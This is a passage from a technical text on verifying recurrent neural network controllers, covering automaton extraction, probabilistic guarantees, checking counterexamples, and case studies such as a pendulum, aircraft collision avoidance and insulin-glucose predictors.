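For the main experiment, Khmelnitsky and colleagues generated 30 random automata with up to 30 states and five symbols, and trained an LSTM to imitate each one. They then checked 138 requirements, all of which a perfectly trained network would meet, with a limit of ten minutes per check. The networks classified sequences and did not control a plant.

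| Method | Mean time | Violations found | Mean length of violation | Mean number of queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 92 s | 122 | 111 | 286,063 |
| Extract first, then check | 444 s | 30 | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Property-directed | 21 s | 109 | 11 | 28,318 |

The property-directed method was much better than extracting an automaton first, and its final automata averaged 26 states instead of 319. Random sampling found the most violations, but they were ten times as long as the property-directed method's and therefore harder to interpret.

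The number of violations found also depends on how the method samples sequences in step 4. In a separate test with a 300-second limit, it found 109 violations when the current automaton guided the sampling and 94 when it sampled without guidance. A third variant, which favoured sequences where the network's output was close to the decision threshold, found 30.

*Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the work, tests the three methods on seven networks that recognise chains of contact between people, as in tracing an infection. All three found a violation in every network. Sampling took 0.48 seconds on average and the property-directed method took 0.41, while extracting a finite-state model first took 656. Plain sampling is therefore about as fast as the property-directed method when violations are common.

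### What "probably approximately correct" covers

When these methods find no violation, they guarantee with confidence $1-\delta$ that a random sequence breaks the requirement with probability at most $\varepsilon$. This guarantee is called "probably approximately correct", and $\delta$ limits the chance that the sample was misleading.

The required sample size follows from a short calculation. If violations have probability $\varepsilon$ or more, the chance that $m$ independent samples contain none is at most

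$$(1-\varepsilon)^m \le e^{-\varepsilon m}$$

Suppose an extracted automaton disagrees with the network on a random input with probability greater than $\varepsilon$. The chance that the two agree on all $m$ independent samples is at most $\delta$ if $m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$. For $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.001$, about 6,900 samples are enough. L* performs several equivalence checks, and a wrong automaton could pass any of them by luck, so the sample has to grow from one check to the next to keep the total chance of error below $\delta$.

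The calculation also casts doubt on part of the speed comparison above. With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.0005$, the property-directed method needed about 16,600 samples for its first check. The formula that Khmelnitsky and colleagues used for plain sampling requires 16.6 million, although a formula like the one above would have been enough. If all 16 sampling runs that found nothing reached the ten-minute limit, they account for about 70 of the 92 seconds.

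Like the sampling bound for plant models described earlier, this guarantee covers only the distribution the method samples from, and it permits rare violations. With five equally likely symbols, a network could violate its requirement on every sequence that begins with a particular six-symbol pattern. At most 1 in 15,625 random sequences begins that way, well within the 1 in 2,000 that $\varepsilon = 0.0005$ allows. But in a closed loop, the controller's own actions could lead to that pattern every time.

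Mayr and colleagues use L* to learn an automaton for the violations alone, meaning the sequences that the network accepts and the requirement forbids. If the automaton accepts no sequences and passes the equivalence check, the guarantee above applies. If it accepts any, the network certainly violates the requirement, because L* has already run the network on a real violation. The requirement can be any program that classifies sequences, including another network.

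They tested this on a network trained on event sequences from a cruise controller. The requirement was that no brake event occur before the car has accelerated. Their method found no violation in any run and never took more than 0.7 seconds. They also tried extracting an automaton from the network and then checking the automaton, in 15 runs. Eight runs timed out after 200 seconds, and five of the seven resulting automata broke the requirement. These violations were probably false alarms, because in a test of two million random sequences, the network and such an automaton never both accepted a sequence that broke the requirement.

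Another network sorted computer logs into normal and abnormal. In a test on 33,600 logs, it never labelled an abnormal log as normal. But in every run, the method found sequences that the network labelled as normal even though they contained symbols seen only in abnormal logs. It usually found the first one in a few seconds.

### Extracting a controller and checking it with its plant

None of these experiments included a plant, and Khmelnitsky and colleagues leave closed loops to future work. Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2021) check the whole loop in *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. Their plant model has finitely many states, actions and observations, and gives the probability of each next state. Several states can produce the same observation, so the controller needs memory.

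One method is to train an LSTM to choose actions and then extract a finite-state controller from it. The controller has a finite set of memory nodes, a rule that selects an action based on the current node and observation, and another that selects the next node. In the smallest example of this method, a run starts with equal probability in one of three states that look identical, and the controller must reach a goal with probability at least 0.9. A one-node controller that always moves up succeeds with probability 1/3, but a two-node controller can meet the requirement by alternating between up and down.

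To extract the controller, Carr and colleagues insert a small network that compresses the hidden state into $B$ numbers and rounds each to −1, 0 or 1, so the controller has at most $3^B$ memory nodes. They then simulate the modified LSTM and record which node follows which.

The controller and plant together form a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities. A model checker can solve linear equations to calculate the exact probability that this chain meets the requirement. The requirement can be anything expressible in linear temporal logic, such as visiting two places again and again without ever hitting an obstacle.

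If the probability is too low, the model checker identifies the critical combinations of plant state and memory node. If the controller's choices of action there are close to random, the LSTM was probably trained on too few examples, so the method generates new training runs that start from the critical states. If the choices are definite but wrong, the method increases $B$ and extracts a controller with more memory. In the small example, the one-node controller always moves up, so the method adds memory.

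The benchmarks are square grids in which the controller observes only its surroundings. In the navigation task, it must reach a goal while avoiding fixed obstacles and one that moves at random. In the slippery task, it must travel back and forth between two places while sometimes sliding sideways. The table compares the extracted controllers with PRISM-POMDP, a tool that computes controllers directly from the plant model. Each entry gives the probability of success and the computing time.

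| Task and grid | PRISM-POMDP | Extracted controller |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 3 × 3 | 0.84 (74 s) | 0.80 (123 s) |
| Navigation, 4 × 4 | 0.93 (1,035 s) | 0.92 (160 s) |
| Navigation, 5 × 5 | out of memory | 0.95 (312 s) |
| Navigation, 10 × 10 | out of memory | 0.85 (2,561 s) |
| Navigation, 30 × 30 | out of memory | 0.97 (61,350 s) |
| Slippery, 4 × 4 | 0.90 (5 s) | 0.80 (180 s) |
| Slippery, 20 × 20 | out of memory | 0.99 (2,385 s) |

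The 30 × 30 task had about four million states, and the 40 × 40 task timed out. Verification took only about two of the 312 seconds for the 5 × 5 grid, while training took two thirds of the time. Carr and colleagues describe the controllers as within 2 per cent of the optimum, but the one for the small slippery grid is ten percentage points below PRISM-POMDP's. A success rate of 0.95 means that one run in 20 fails. The method calculates this risk exactly for the model, but a safety-critical system would usually need a far lower one.

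The method did worse on a task in which a rover can test rocks before drilling. The training runs came from a policy with access to the full state of the plant, so they never included actions taken only to gather information. Carr and colleagues had to add such actions by hand, and on a 5 × 5 grid the controller's average reward was 15.0, compared with 19.2 for a conventional solver.

### When the proof applies to the network

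All these probabilities apply to the extracted controller. Carr and colleagues state that the guarantees "do not directly carry over" to the LSTM. They build the controller from sampled runs, and an unusual history could bring the LSTM to a hidden state where it acts differently from the controller. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers two other ways to extract a controller, but both also match the network's decisions only on sampled runs.

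To show that the network behaves like the finite-state controller, an engineer could assign a region of hidden states to each of the controller's memory nodes and prove two conditions. First, throughout each node's region, the network outputs the same action as the controller does at that node. Second, for every observation, the network's update maps the whole region into the region of the controller's next node. If the initial hidden state also lies in the initial node's region, the network and the controller act identically in every run, so the proof about the controller also applies to the network. This is another inductive argument, so a solver has to check only single steps.

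The 23-state machine for the tank passes this test. State 90, for example, stands for all values of $u$ above 85 and up to 90. The valve opens only above 90, so all these values lead to the same action. Each step changes $u$ by a multiple of 5 or replaces it with the reading plus 5, so values that share a state before a step still share one after it. If the original controller opened the valve above 88 instead, state 90 would contain values that require different actions, and the proof would not transfer to the controller.

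A statistical comparison is easier but gives a weaker guarantee. An engineer can simulate the network and the controller side by side with the same random events, so that their runs are identical until they first choose different actions. If they disagree in at most 0.1 per cent of runs, the network's probability of success is at most 0.1 percentage points below the controller's. About 4,600 simulated runs without a disagreement establish this limit with 99 per cent confidence, provided that the plant model's probabilities are right.

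The simplest solution is to deploy the extracted controller and discard the network, because the proof then applies directly. The controller is a table of actions and next nodes, so it is easier to inspect than the network. It may also perform worse. Carr and colleagues compare their controllers only with other solvers, so the size of any loss is unknown. A system that uses camera images or continuous measurements would also need a component that sorts them into a finite set of observations, and the proof would depend on that component.

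## Telling real counterexamples from false ones

A reported violation may come from a fault in the network, but it may also come from the verifier's arithmetic, its description of the network's memory, the plant model or a badly written requirement. Five questions help to tell these cases apart.

| Question | What to do if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Does the deployed network make the reported decisions when run? | Check rounding and the encoding, then search again for a clearer violation |
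| Can a real history produce the hidden state? | Exclude the state with a proven condition, then verify again |
| Does the real plant follow the modelled path? | Improve the plant model, then verify again |
| Does the requirement forbid the right thing? | Correct the requirement, then verify again |
| Could the case arise often enough to matter? | Record the risk and the assumptions behind the estimate |

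A counterexample is spurious if the network, the memory or the plant cannot behave as reported. If all three can, but the requirement forbids something harmless, the counterexample is real and the requirement is wrong. If the answer to all five questions is yes, the network needs repair.

### Running the network in its own arithmetic

To replay a counterexample, an engineer starts the network from its initial hidden state, feeds in the reported inputs in order and compares each decision with the one the verifier reported. Some verifiers return only a hidden state and a single input. Running that one step shows how the network responds in that state, but not whether it can reach that state from its initial one.

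The replay has to use the software and hardware of the deployed system. Most verifiers analyse a network that computes with exact real numbers, while the deployed network uses floating-point numbers and rounds after every operation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows how much this rounding can matter. In double precision with downward rounding, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ gives 0 when computed from left to right, but $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ gives 1. Parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order each time, so a single replay may not be enough.

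A recurrent network can carry such an error forward. Suppose the original memory cell holds $2^{24}$, or 16,777,216, and receives an input of 1 at every step. Its output keeps rising in exact arithmetic, but in single precision with ordinary rounding, adding 1 gives $2^{24}$ again, so the output never changes. A verifier could correctly report that the exact cell exceeds 16,777,216, but the deployed cell would never reproduce the violation.

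Rounding also affects proofs. Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier's bounds can be correct for a network computed in exact arithmetic but fail for the deployed network. They built classifiers with hidden behaviour that depends on the order or precision of the arithmetic, and none of the verifiers they tested was reliable on them. An attacker would have to build such a network deliberately, so the result does not show that ordinary networks often differ this much from their exact versions.

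If the violation does not reproduce, the next step depends on how close the decision was. When a controller picks the action with the higher score and the two scores differ by less than the rounding error, the deployed network may still make the reported choice for a slightly different input, so nearby inputs are worth searching on the deployed system. If the scores are far apart, a mistake in the verifier or in the translation of the network is the more likely cause, and it puts the verifier's proofs in doubt too. In either case, the engineer can have the solver search for a violation that exceeds the limit by more than rounding could explain.

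### Finding a history for the hidden state

A counterexample from unrolling includes the history of inputs that led to it, because the solver chooses every input from the first step. Methods that use invariants or check single steps may return a memory with no such history, like the memory of 15 in the earlier weak-invariant example.

An exact solver can search for the missing history. The query should cover any sequence of $n$ steps, with the plant in the loop, that leads to the network taking the forbidden action. It should not require the exact hidden state that was reported, because many nearby states may lead to the same mistake. Any sequence the solver finds is a complete counterexample, but if it finds none, a longer history might still exist.

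To rule out histories of every length, the engineer needs an invariant that excludes the state. For the tank with the noisy sensor, the earlier invariant requires the remembered maximum to be at or above the level, so adding it to the formula removes every counterexample in which that maximum is lower.

For a trained network, such a condition may be hard to find. Marzari and colleagues note in their survey that standard bounds on the hidden state tend to include states that no real history produces, because the methods cannot rule them out. An alternative is to estimate which hidden states are feasible.

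### RNN-ProVe

Marzari and Marchesini published RNN-ProVe, a tool for this purpose, in May 2026. It estimates what share of a controller's feasible hidden states lead to a forbidden action in a given situation.

1. While the controller trains, the tool records which hidden states occur in which states of the plant.
2. It uses these pairs to train a classifier, a small network that predicts whether a hidden state is feasible in a given plant state.
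3. It draws hidden states uniformly at random, keeps those that the classifier accepts, and runs the controller on them with the current observation. The estimate is the share of accepted states that lead to the forbidden action.

The paper does not explain where the classifier's examples of infeasible states come from.

The tool's guarantee combines two sources of error. Let $\hat e$ be the classifier's error rate on $M$ held-out examples, and let $N$ be the number of accepted hidden states. The required sample sizes are

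$$M \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta_{\text{clf}})}{2\varepsilon_{\text{clf}}^2}, \qquad N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta_{\text{ver}})}{2\varepsilon_{\text{ver}}^2}$$

Both formulas follow from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent samples is likely to differ from the true average. According to the paper, the estimate is within $\hat e + \varepsilon_{\text{clf}} + \varepsilon_{\text{ver}}$ of the true value with probability at least $1 - \delta_{\text{clf}} - \delta_{\text{ver}}$. For example, if the classifier is wrong on 1 per cent of the examples ($\hat e = 0.01$), with $\varepsilon_{\text{clf}} = \varepsilon_{\text{ver}} = 0.02$ and $\delta_{\text{clf}} = \delta_{\text{ver}} = 0.0005$, about 10,370 samples of each kind give an error of at most five percentage points with 99.9 per cent confidence.

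Marzari and Marchesini tested the tool on GRU controllers that navigate a square grid. The controller observes only the adjacent cells and must not make a move that causes a collision. They trained ten controllers for each grid size and drew a million hidden states. For comparison, they adapted POPQORN, the bounding tool described earlier, to calculate the volume of violating states, using the same classifier. The table gives the average violation rates.

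| Grid | GRU units | Uniform hidden states | RNN-ProVe | Stated error, percentage points | Volume calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 4 | 23.87% | 1.42% | 1.00 | 1.43% |
| 8 × 8 | 8 | 21.24% | 13.37% | 1.05 | 13.01% |
| 16 × 16 | 12 | 4.94% | 0.79% | 2.61 | timed out |

Without the classifier, the estimated violation rate on the smallest grid is 17 times as high. Most of those violations come from hidden states that the classifier rejects. On the 8 × 8 grid, however, a substantial share of violations remains, concentrated near certain obstacles. These failures had not shown up in the average reward during training.

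RNN-ProVe's sampling took less than 0.03 seconds per grid. The volume calculation took 216 seconds on the 4 × 4 grid and 1,051 seconds on the 8 × 8 grid, and did not finish within 45 minutes on the largest grid. In another task, where two agents push a box together, the tool's estimates for the agent with the higher rate were 1.18 per cent on a 10 × 10 grid and 1.73 per cent on a 20 × 20 grid.

On the 16 × 16 grid, the stated error is larger than the estimate, so even if the guarantee is valid, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 3.4 per cent.

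### Whether the classifier's error rate carries over

The guarantee depends on the classifier's error rate on uniformly drawn hidden states, because those are the states it has to classify. Marzari and Marchesini instead measure its error on held-out pairs recorded during training. Hoeffding's inequality applies only to the distribution the samples came from, so a low error on the recorded pairs does not imply a low error on uniform draws.

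The published figures suggest that the classifier's 0.03 per cent error rate on the recorded pairs does not hold for uniformly drawn hidden states. On the 4 × 4 grid, it accepted 127,359 of a million such states. For the error rate to be the same, feasible states would have to fill about an eighth of the hidden space. But this task has finitely many observations and actions, so it has finitely many histories of any given length, and each produces one hidden state. A finite set of points has no volume, so a uniform draw will almost certainly miss them all. Strictly speaking, nearly every accepted state is therefore infeasible, and the classifier's error rate on uniform draws is close to 13 per cent.

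A looser definition could count a hidden state as feasible if it is close enough to one that a history produces. The acceptances might then be correct, but the paper gives no threshold for closeness. On the 4 × 4 grid, the volume calculation gave 1.44 per cent when an exact feasibility test replaced the classifier, almost the same as RNN-ProVe's 1.42 per cent. This agreement supports the estimate for that grid, but the paper does not describe the exact test and reports it only for the smallest task.

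The theorem also defines the violation rate as a share of the whole hidden space, while the table of experimental results gives it as a share of accepted states. On the smallest grid, the reported 1.42 per cent is about 1,800 violations among 127,359 accepted states, or 0.18 per cent of the million samples. The difference matters most on the 16 × 16 grid, where the classifier was wrong on 1.64 per cent of recorded pairs. At that error rate, it would make 16,400 mistakes on a million uniform draws, but the tool found only about 1,000 violations among the accepted states. The reported rate of 0.79 per cent could therefore be far from the true one.

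The engineer can get a simpler estimate without the classifier by running the finished controller many times, recording the hidden states that occur, and counting how many lead to the forbidden action. Hoeffding's inequality then applies directly if the runs are independent and each contributes one hidden state. The result holds only for the distribution of those runs, but every hidden state in that distribution is feasible.

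The classifier can help engineers decide which counterexamples to examine first, but it cannot show whether a particular one is real. If it accepts the hidden state, an engineer still has to find a history that leads there, and it may reject a reachable state because training never explored the relevant history.

### Replaying the pendulum

Akintunde and colleagues found a three-step counterexample for their recurrent pendulum controller. The pendulum starts upright and at rest. The controller pushes with a force of −1 three times, and the pendulum reaches an angle of −0.046 radians with an angular velocity of −0.472. That angle is past the limit of −π/70 (about −0.0449) by only about 0.001 radians, less than a tenth of a degree. The verifier used a network that only approximates the pendulum's physics, so an error that small in the network could have created the violation.

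The original task, Pendulum-v0, is a simulation with known equations. With $a_k$ for the push, they are

$$\dot\theta_{k+1} = \dot\theta_k + 0.05\,(15 \sin\theta_k + 3a_k), \qquad \theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + 0.05\,\dot\theta_{k+1}$$

The numbers follow from a gravity of 10, a mass and length of 1, and a time step of 0.05 seconds, as in a version of the simulator by Google (2020). Farama's *Pendulum* documentation confirms the gravity value and states that the current version behaves the same as v0. Replaying the three pushes gives the following path.

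| Step | Push | Angle | Angular velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.0075 | −0.1500 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.0228 | −0.3056 |
| 3 | −1 | −0.0464 | −0.4727 |

The final angle is about 0.0015 radians past the limit, so the simulated pendulum follows the reported path and the approximation did not create the violation.

This calculation takes the three pushes as given. To confirm that the network would choose them, the engineer would also have to run the controller on the observations in the table, which differ slightly from those in the approximate model. Even one different choice can change the result. If the controller pushed with +1 at the third step instead, the angle would be −0.0314, well within the limit.

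The pendulum has not yet fallen when the violation occurs. If the controller pushes with +1 from the fourth step onwards, the pendulum leans about 5.1 degrees to the left and then starts to return. If it pushes with −1 a fourth time, later pushes of +1 cannot stop the fall. Akintunde and colleagues report that the controller does not act to reverse the motion in their trace, so the fault appears to be real. A replay over more steps would show whether the controller recovers in time.

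If the replay had stayed within the limit, the engineer would have needed a better plant model. The existing proofs would also have been in doubt, because an approximation error that creates a false violation in one run can hide a real one in another.

### Checking the requirement against simple controllers

As noted earlier, a pendulum that falls to the right still meets the requirement. A second weakness, which is harder to see, is that no controller restricted to pushes of −1 and +1 can move the pendulum further left in three steps than the reported run does. That run starts upright and at rest, the leftmost permitted state, and pushes left at every step. Continuing it shows when each of the four limits could first be violated.

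| Limit to the left | First step at which any controller can exceed it |
|---|---|
| π/10 | 8 |
| π/30 | 5 |
| π/50 | 4 |
| π/70 | 3 |

For shorter horizons, the requirement holds for every such controller, including one that always pushes left. This is true of 16 of the 32 combinations of limit and horizon that Akintunde and colleagues checked. A proof in these cases does not show whether the network learned to balance. The sudden drops in solving time for Input on Demand, described earlier, occur at exactly the steps where exceeding each limit first becomes physically possible, which suggests that the trained network exceeds each limit as soon as it can.

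A better requirement would limit the lean in both directions at every step. The limit would have to be at least about 0.0625 radians (3.6 degrees), because a pendulum that starts as far to the right as permitted, moving right at the highest permitted speed, leans that far even if the controller pushes left at every step.

Trying out simple controllers in this way can expose problems with the requirements. A requirement is too weak if a deliberately bad controller passes it. If the best possible controller fails, the requirement is too strict or the range of starting states is too wide. The engineer should be able to justify any change by the needs of the plant, because loosening a limit until the network passes doesn't make the plant safer.

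### How often a violation would arise

A formal check and random tests can give quite different results for the same network, as a study of aircraft collision avoidance shows. In 2022 conference slides for *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues present a simplified game in which two aircraft fly towards each other. One steers up or down to cause a collision, while the other has to avoid it with as little change in altitude as possible. The evading aircraft can accelerate slightly harder. Its controller is a feed-forward network with two hidden layers of 16 units.

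The study checks only critical states, where the right action keeps the aircraft safe whatever the other aircraft does, but the wrong action may not. If the network chooses a safe action in every critical state, it avoids every collision that was avoidable at the start.

Genin and colleagues divided the possible encounters into 23.2 million cells by relative altitude, relative vertical speed and time until the aircraft come into horizontal conflict. About 185,000 cells, or 0.8 per cent, could contain critical states. They used the SMT solver Z3 to search each of these for an unsafe action. Z3 proved 21,400 cells safe, about 12 per cent, and reported a counterexample in more than 90 per cent of the rest, or at least 147,000 cells.

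However, only 9.9 per cent of randomly sampled encounters entered a critical cell. The slides present this as good news, and it does limit the risk, because an encounter that stays outside the critical cells cannot reach any of the reported violations. Entering a critical cell may not lead to a collision either. The network may choose a safe action at the point the encounter passes through, or the other aircraft may not make a manoeuvre that turns a mistake into a collision. Some of the counterexamples may also be spurious, because the study replaced the exact boundaries between safe and unsafe actions with cautious approximations.

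But one encounter in ten is not rare for a system meant to prevent collisions. The percentage also depends on how the other aircraft behaves in the sampled encounters, which the slides do not describe. The slides show that the network often avoids critical situations, but not that it handles them well.

### When rarity is an excuse

A low probability can justify accepting a violation if the requirement allows some risk and the estimate reflects real operation. But a single real counterexample, however unlikely, disproves the claim that a violation never happens.

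The probability has to refer to a useful unit of time. Suppose a controller makes 50 decisions per second, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of starting a dangerous run. At 180,000 decisions per hour, such a run would start about every five and a half hours on one machine, and about every 20 seconds across a fleet of 1,000.

The estimate must also allow for errors that occur together, such as those of the operator who ignores all advice. If a tank sensor's errors are independent and uniform between −5 and 5, the chance that it reads at least 4 units too low six times in a row is one in a million, but a sensor with a constant error of −4.5 does so every time.

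The controller's own actions can also make a rare situation common. A hidden state that almost never appears in random tests might occur after every emergency stop. The estimate should therefore come from closed-loop runs, including some that begin with unusual but possible events. If an attacker can influence the inputs, random sampling is not a good guide at all.

Very small probabilities take many samples to measure. Estimating a violation rate to within one in a million with 99 per cent confidence takes about 2.6 trillion samples by Hoeffding's inequality. Showing only that the rate is below one in a million, with the same confidence, takes about 4.6 million independent runs with no violations. Marzari and Marchesini acknowledge that RNN-ProVe is less suitable for extremely rare violations for this reason.

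A counterexample is one point, so its own probability is often zero. The risk depends on the size and likelihood of the region of similar failures around it. Marzari and colleagues recommend mapping such regions to judge the remaining risk, though their reported results are for feed-forward networks. On a vertical collision-avoidance benchmark, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map all the unsafe inputs, while a probabilistic method found 90.5 per cent of them in 0.3 seconds. The faster map is useful for estimating risk and finding examples for retraining, but an input outside it may still be unsafe.

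Whether violations are acceptable depends as much on their consequences as on their frequency. An adviser that occasionally recommends draining a tank too early may waste some water, and an operator can ignore the recommendation. A controller that occasionally fails to open the valve may flood a building, so a violation rate that is acceptable for the adviser could be unacceptable for the controller.

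### Repairing the network and verifying it again

Akintunde and colleagues suggest retraining the controller after a violation and then verifying it again. A simple way to retrain it is to add the counterexample, paired with the correct action, to the training data. In reinforcement learning, the engineer can start more training runs near the failure or increase the penalty for it. Either way, the engineer should first establish that the counterexample is real, because training on impossible histories uses network capacity on situations that never occur and may worsen the network's behaviour in real ones.

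Fixing one counterexample does not necessarily fix the fault behind it. Suppose the level in the original tank must stay between 70 and 100, and a controller opens the valve only when the level exceeds 95. The verifier reports that the valve stays shut at 93, and full inflow then raises the level to 103. Retraining changes the threshold, and the new controller opens the valve at 93. The table shows what can happen at several thresholds if the tank starts within its limits.

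| Threshold | Valve at 93 | Highest level after a step with the valve shut | Lowest level after a step with the valve open | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | shut | 105 | 80 | can overflow |
| 92 | open | 102 | 77 | can still overflow |
| 80 | open | 90 | 65 | can drain too far |
| 88 | open | 98 | 73 | safe |

With a threshold of 92, the controller passes the reported example but fails at a level of 91. With a threshold of 80, it no longer overflows but can break a requirement that it met before. Only thresholds from 85 to 90 satisfy both limits. All three new controllers would pass a replay of the original counterexample, but only the one with a threshold of 88 would pass full verification.

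In a trained network, side effects are harder to predict because the same weights affect many decisions. Retraining a recurrent network can also change the hidden state that a given history produces, so an invariant proven for the old network may be false for the new one. An automaton extracted from the old network no longer describes the new one, and RNN-ProVe needs a new classifier because the feasible hidden states have changed. Old invariants can still serve as first guesses, but the solver has to check them again.

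The engineer can first replay all the counterexamples found so far on the retrained network, which takes seconds and often reveals a failed repair. A collection of related violations, such as the repeating patterns from an extracted automaton, is a better test than one sequence. If the network passes, the verifier still has to check every requirement over the full horizon and the full range of starting states. This may produce new counterexamples and another round of retraining, and the process is not guaranteed to end with a network that passes.

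Another option is to leave the network unchanged and add a safety mechanism that replaces unsafe actions. For the tank, a rule could open the valve whenever the level exceeds 90, whatever the network outputs. The proof that the tank won't overflow then depends on the rule and the plant model, so it still holds if the network later changes. However, the rule also changes the levels the network receives as input, which may lead to hidden states that never occurred without the rule. Any other requirement that depends on the network's outputs has to be verified again with the rule in place.

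## What the results show about generalisation from training data

Neither a test set nor a proof alone shows that a network generalises beyond its training data. A test set samples one distribution, and a proof covers every input in a region but only for the stated requirement. Studies that applied verification to networks with good test results have found errors that the tests missed, although several of these studies used feed-forward networks.

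### The statistical limits of a test set

Suppose a recurrent network makes no mistakes on 2,000 independent test sequences. By the earlier formula for random samples, its failure rate is at most about 3 in 2,000, or 0.15 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. This bound holds only for sequences drawn in the same way as the test set.

The bound also assumes that the sequences are independent. If developers cut the 2,000 sequences from 20 long recordings, and failures depend mainly on the recording, the evidence is closer to that of 20 independent tests, which would give a bound of about 14 per cent.

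The developers must also not use the test set until the network is finished. Weiss and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Gorman and Sproat, who trained an LSTM-based network to convert written numbers. It made no errors on 2.2 million development examples, which would normally bound the failure rate at about 1.4 in a million. At that rate, the network should have made 0.3 errors on average in a separate test on 240,000 examples, but it made occasional errors. One possible reason is that developers consult a development set while they build the network, so a perfect score on it partly reflects their choices.

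### An email-address network with a perfect score

In 2018, Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognise simple email addresses made of letters, digits, "@" and full stops. It classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. They then tried to extract an automaton from the network. Within five seconds, the extraction method found that the network accepted 25.net, which has no "@", and it soon found two more such strings, 5x.nem and 2hs.net. A random search found no errors in 400 seconds.

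The network rejected the similar strings 9s.not and 0ch.nom, so its mistake did not follow an obvious pattern. The extraction did not reveal one either. After 178 seconds it proposed a 134-state automaton whose accuracy on the training set was close to random guessing.

These errors are compatible with the test result. About half of the test strings were not addresses, and the network wrongly accepted at most about 0.3 per cent of those. Weiss and colleagues made the non-addresses by changing up to nine characters of generated addresses. The shortest generated address has nine characters, so producing 25.net takes at least three deletions, including the "@". The network could accept many such strings and still have a very low error rate on the test distribution.

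To exclude such errors, an engineer could require the network to reject every string without an "@". About 2.6 billion such strings have six characters or fewer. At a million strings per second, a program could try them all in 44 minutes, and finding no errors would prove that the network meets the requirement up to that length. Trying every such string of nine characters would take about four years, so checking longer strings requires a solver or an invariant.

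### Sequences longer than those in training

A recurrent network accepts sequences of any length, but its training set contains only limited lengths. A simple example shows how it can fail beyond them. Suppose a network must report whether a valve has been opened at least once. Let $x_t$ be 1 if the valve opens at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, and let the memory follow

$$v_t = \min(1,\; 0.9\,v_{t-1} + x_t), \qquad v_0 = 0$$

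The network outputs "yes" if its memory $v_t$ is above 0.5. If the valve opens only at the first step, $v_t$ is 0.53 at step 7 and 0.48 at step 8. The network is therefore correct on every sequence of up to seven steps and wrong on one of the 256 sequences of eight. Unrolling would prove the requirement for seven steps and refute it for eight.

The failure rate on long sequences depends on how often the valve opens. The network is wrong on 0.8 per cent of 100-step sequences when the valve opens at half of all steps, chosen at random, but on 57 per cent when it opens at only 1 per cent of steps, because the last opening is then often more than seven steps old. A test set with frequent openings would therefore understate the failure rate in a plant where openings are rare.

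In any contracting network, the effect of early inputs on memory fades. Proving that a network is contracting therefore also proves that it will eventually fail at any task that needs permanent memory.

Random testing often includes very few long sequences. Khmelnitsky and colleagues generate test sequences by stopping after each symbol with a fixed probability. If this probability is 0.1, the average length is nine, and only about one sequence in 38,000 has 100 symbols or more. A test set of 2,000 would have about a 5 per cent chance of containing a sequence that long.

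Some recurrent networks generalise to much longer sequences. Weiss and colleagues trained GRUs to imitate randomly generated automata with ten states, and checked their accuracy during development on sequences of up to 28 symbols. They then extracted automata from nine of these GRUs, most with 10 or 11 states. On random sequences of 1,000 symbols, the extracted automata agreed with the networks at least 99.9 per cent of the time on average. The networks had apparently learned to keep track of the state over long sequences. This is easier when a task has only ten states to distinguish than when it requires unlimited counting, as recognising balanced brackets does.

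### Glucose predictors that got the effect of insulin wrong

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to lower their blood glucose. An artificial pancreas measures glucose, predicts its future level and chooses the insulin dose. A predictor that associates insulin with rising glucose could lead the device to give more insulin to someone whose glucose is already dangerously low.

Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton (2020), in *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics*, checked three predictors for this error. All three were feed-forward ReLU networks with two small hidden layers, and they predicted the glucose level an hour ahead from the previous 30 minutes of glucose readings and insulin doses. The first was a plain network. The second processed glucose and insulin separately in its first layer. The third had the same structure as the second, with constraints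 on the signs of its weights.

The requirement was that more insulin must never raise the predicted glucose if everything else stays the same. To check this, Kushner and colleagues gave two copies of a network the same inputs, except that one insulin dose was up to 0.1 units higher in the second copy. A MILP solver then searched for the largest amount by which the second prediction could exceed the first. The table also includes a baseline that predicts glucose will stay at its latest reading. Errors are in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).

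| Predictor | Typical error | Predictions within 20% | Insulin requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 46 | 63% | violated |
| Separate first layer | 47 | 62% | violated |
| Separate first layer, constrained weights | 46 | 61% | proven |
| Latest reading | 56 | 58% | holds, because it ignores insulin |

The accuracy figures do not indicate which networks break the requirement. The worst violation was in the second network, where an extra 0.1 units of insulin raised the predicted blood glucose by about 25 mg/dL.

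In the first counterexample Kushner and colleagues describe, the glucose readings zigzagged in a way patients' readings seldom do, so they repeated the check with 10,800 glucose histories recorded from patients and let the solver vary only the insulin doses. The worst violations were almost as large as before. In one, the readings were 81, 79, 77, 76, 75, 72 and 43 mg/dL, the last well below the normal range. Raising one dose from 0.21 to 0.31 units increased the predicted glucose from 181 to 208 mg/dL.

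That last reading is 29 below the one before it, although the study treats 25 as the largest reasonable change in five minutes. The drop could be a sensor fault, but a device in use would receive such readings too. But the insulin doses came from the solver, so the complete history may never have occurred.

### How the data could explain the error

Kushner and colleagues suggest that the networks learned a correlation between insulin and rising glucose. Patients often take a large dose of insulin just before a meal, and the meal then raises their glucose. Since the networks received no information about meals, they could have learned to predict the rise from the insulin dose.

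The study did not test this explanation directly. Kushner and colleagues had removed examples with a recorded meal in the hour between the last input and the predicted value, which should have weakened the correlation. But a meal during the 30 minutes of input could still raise glucose later, and meal records are often incomplete.

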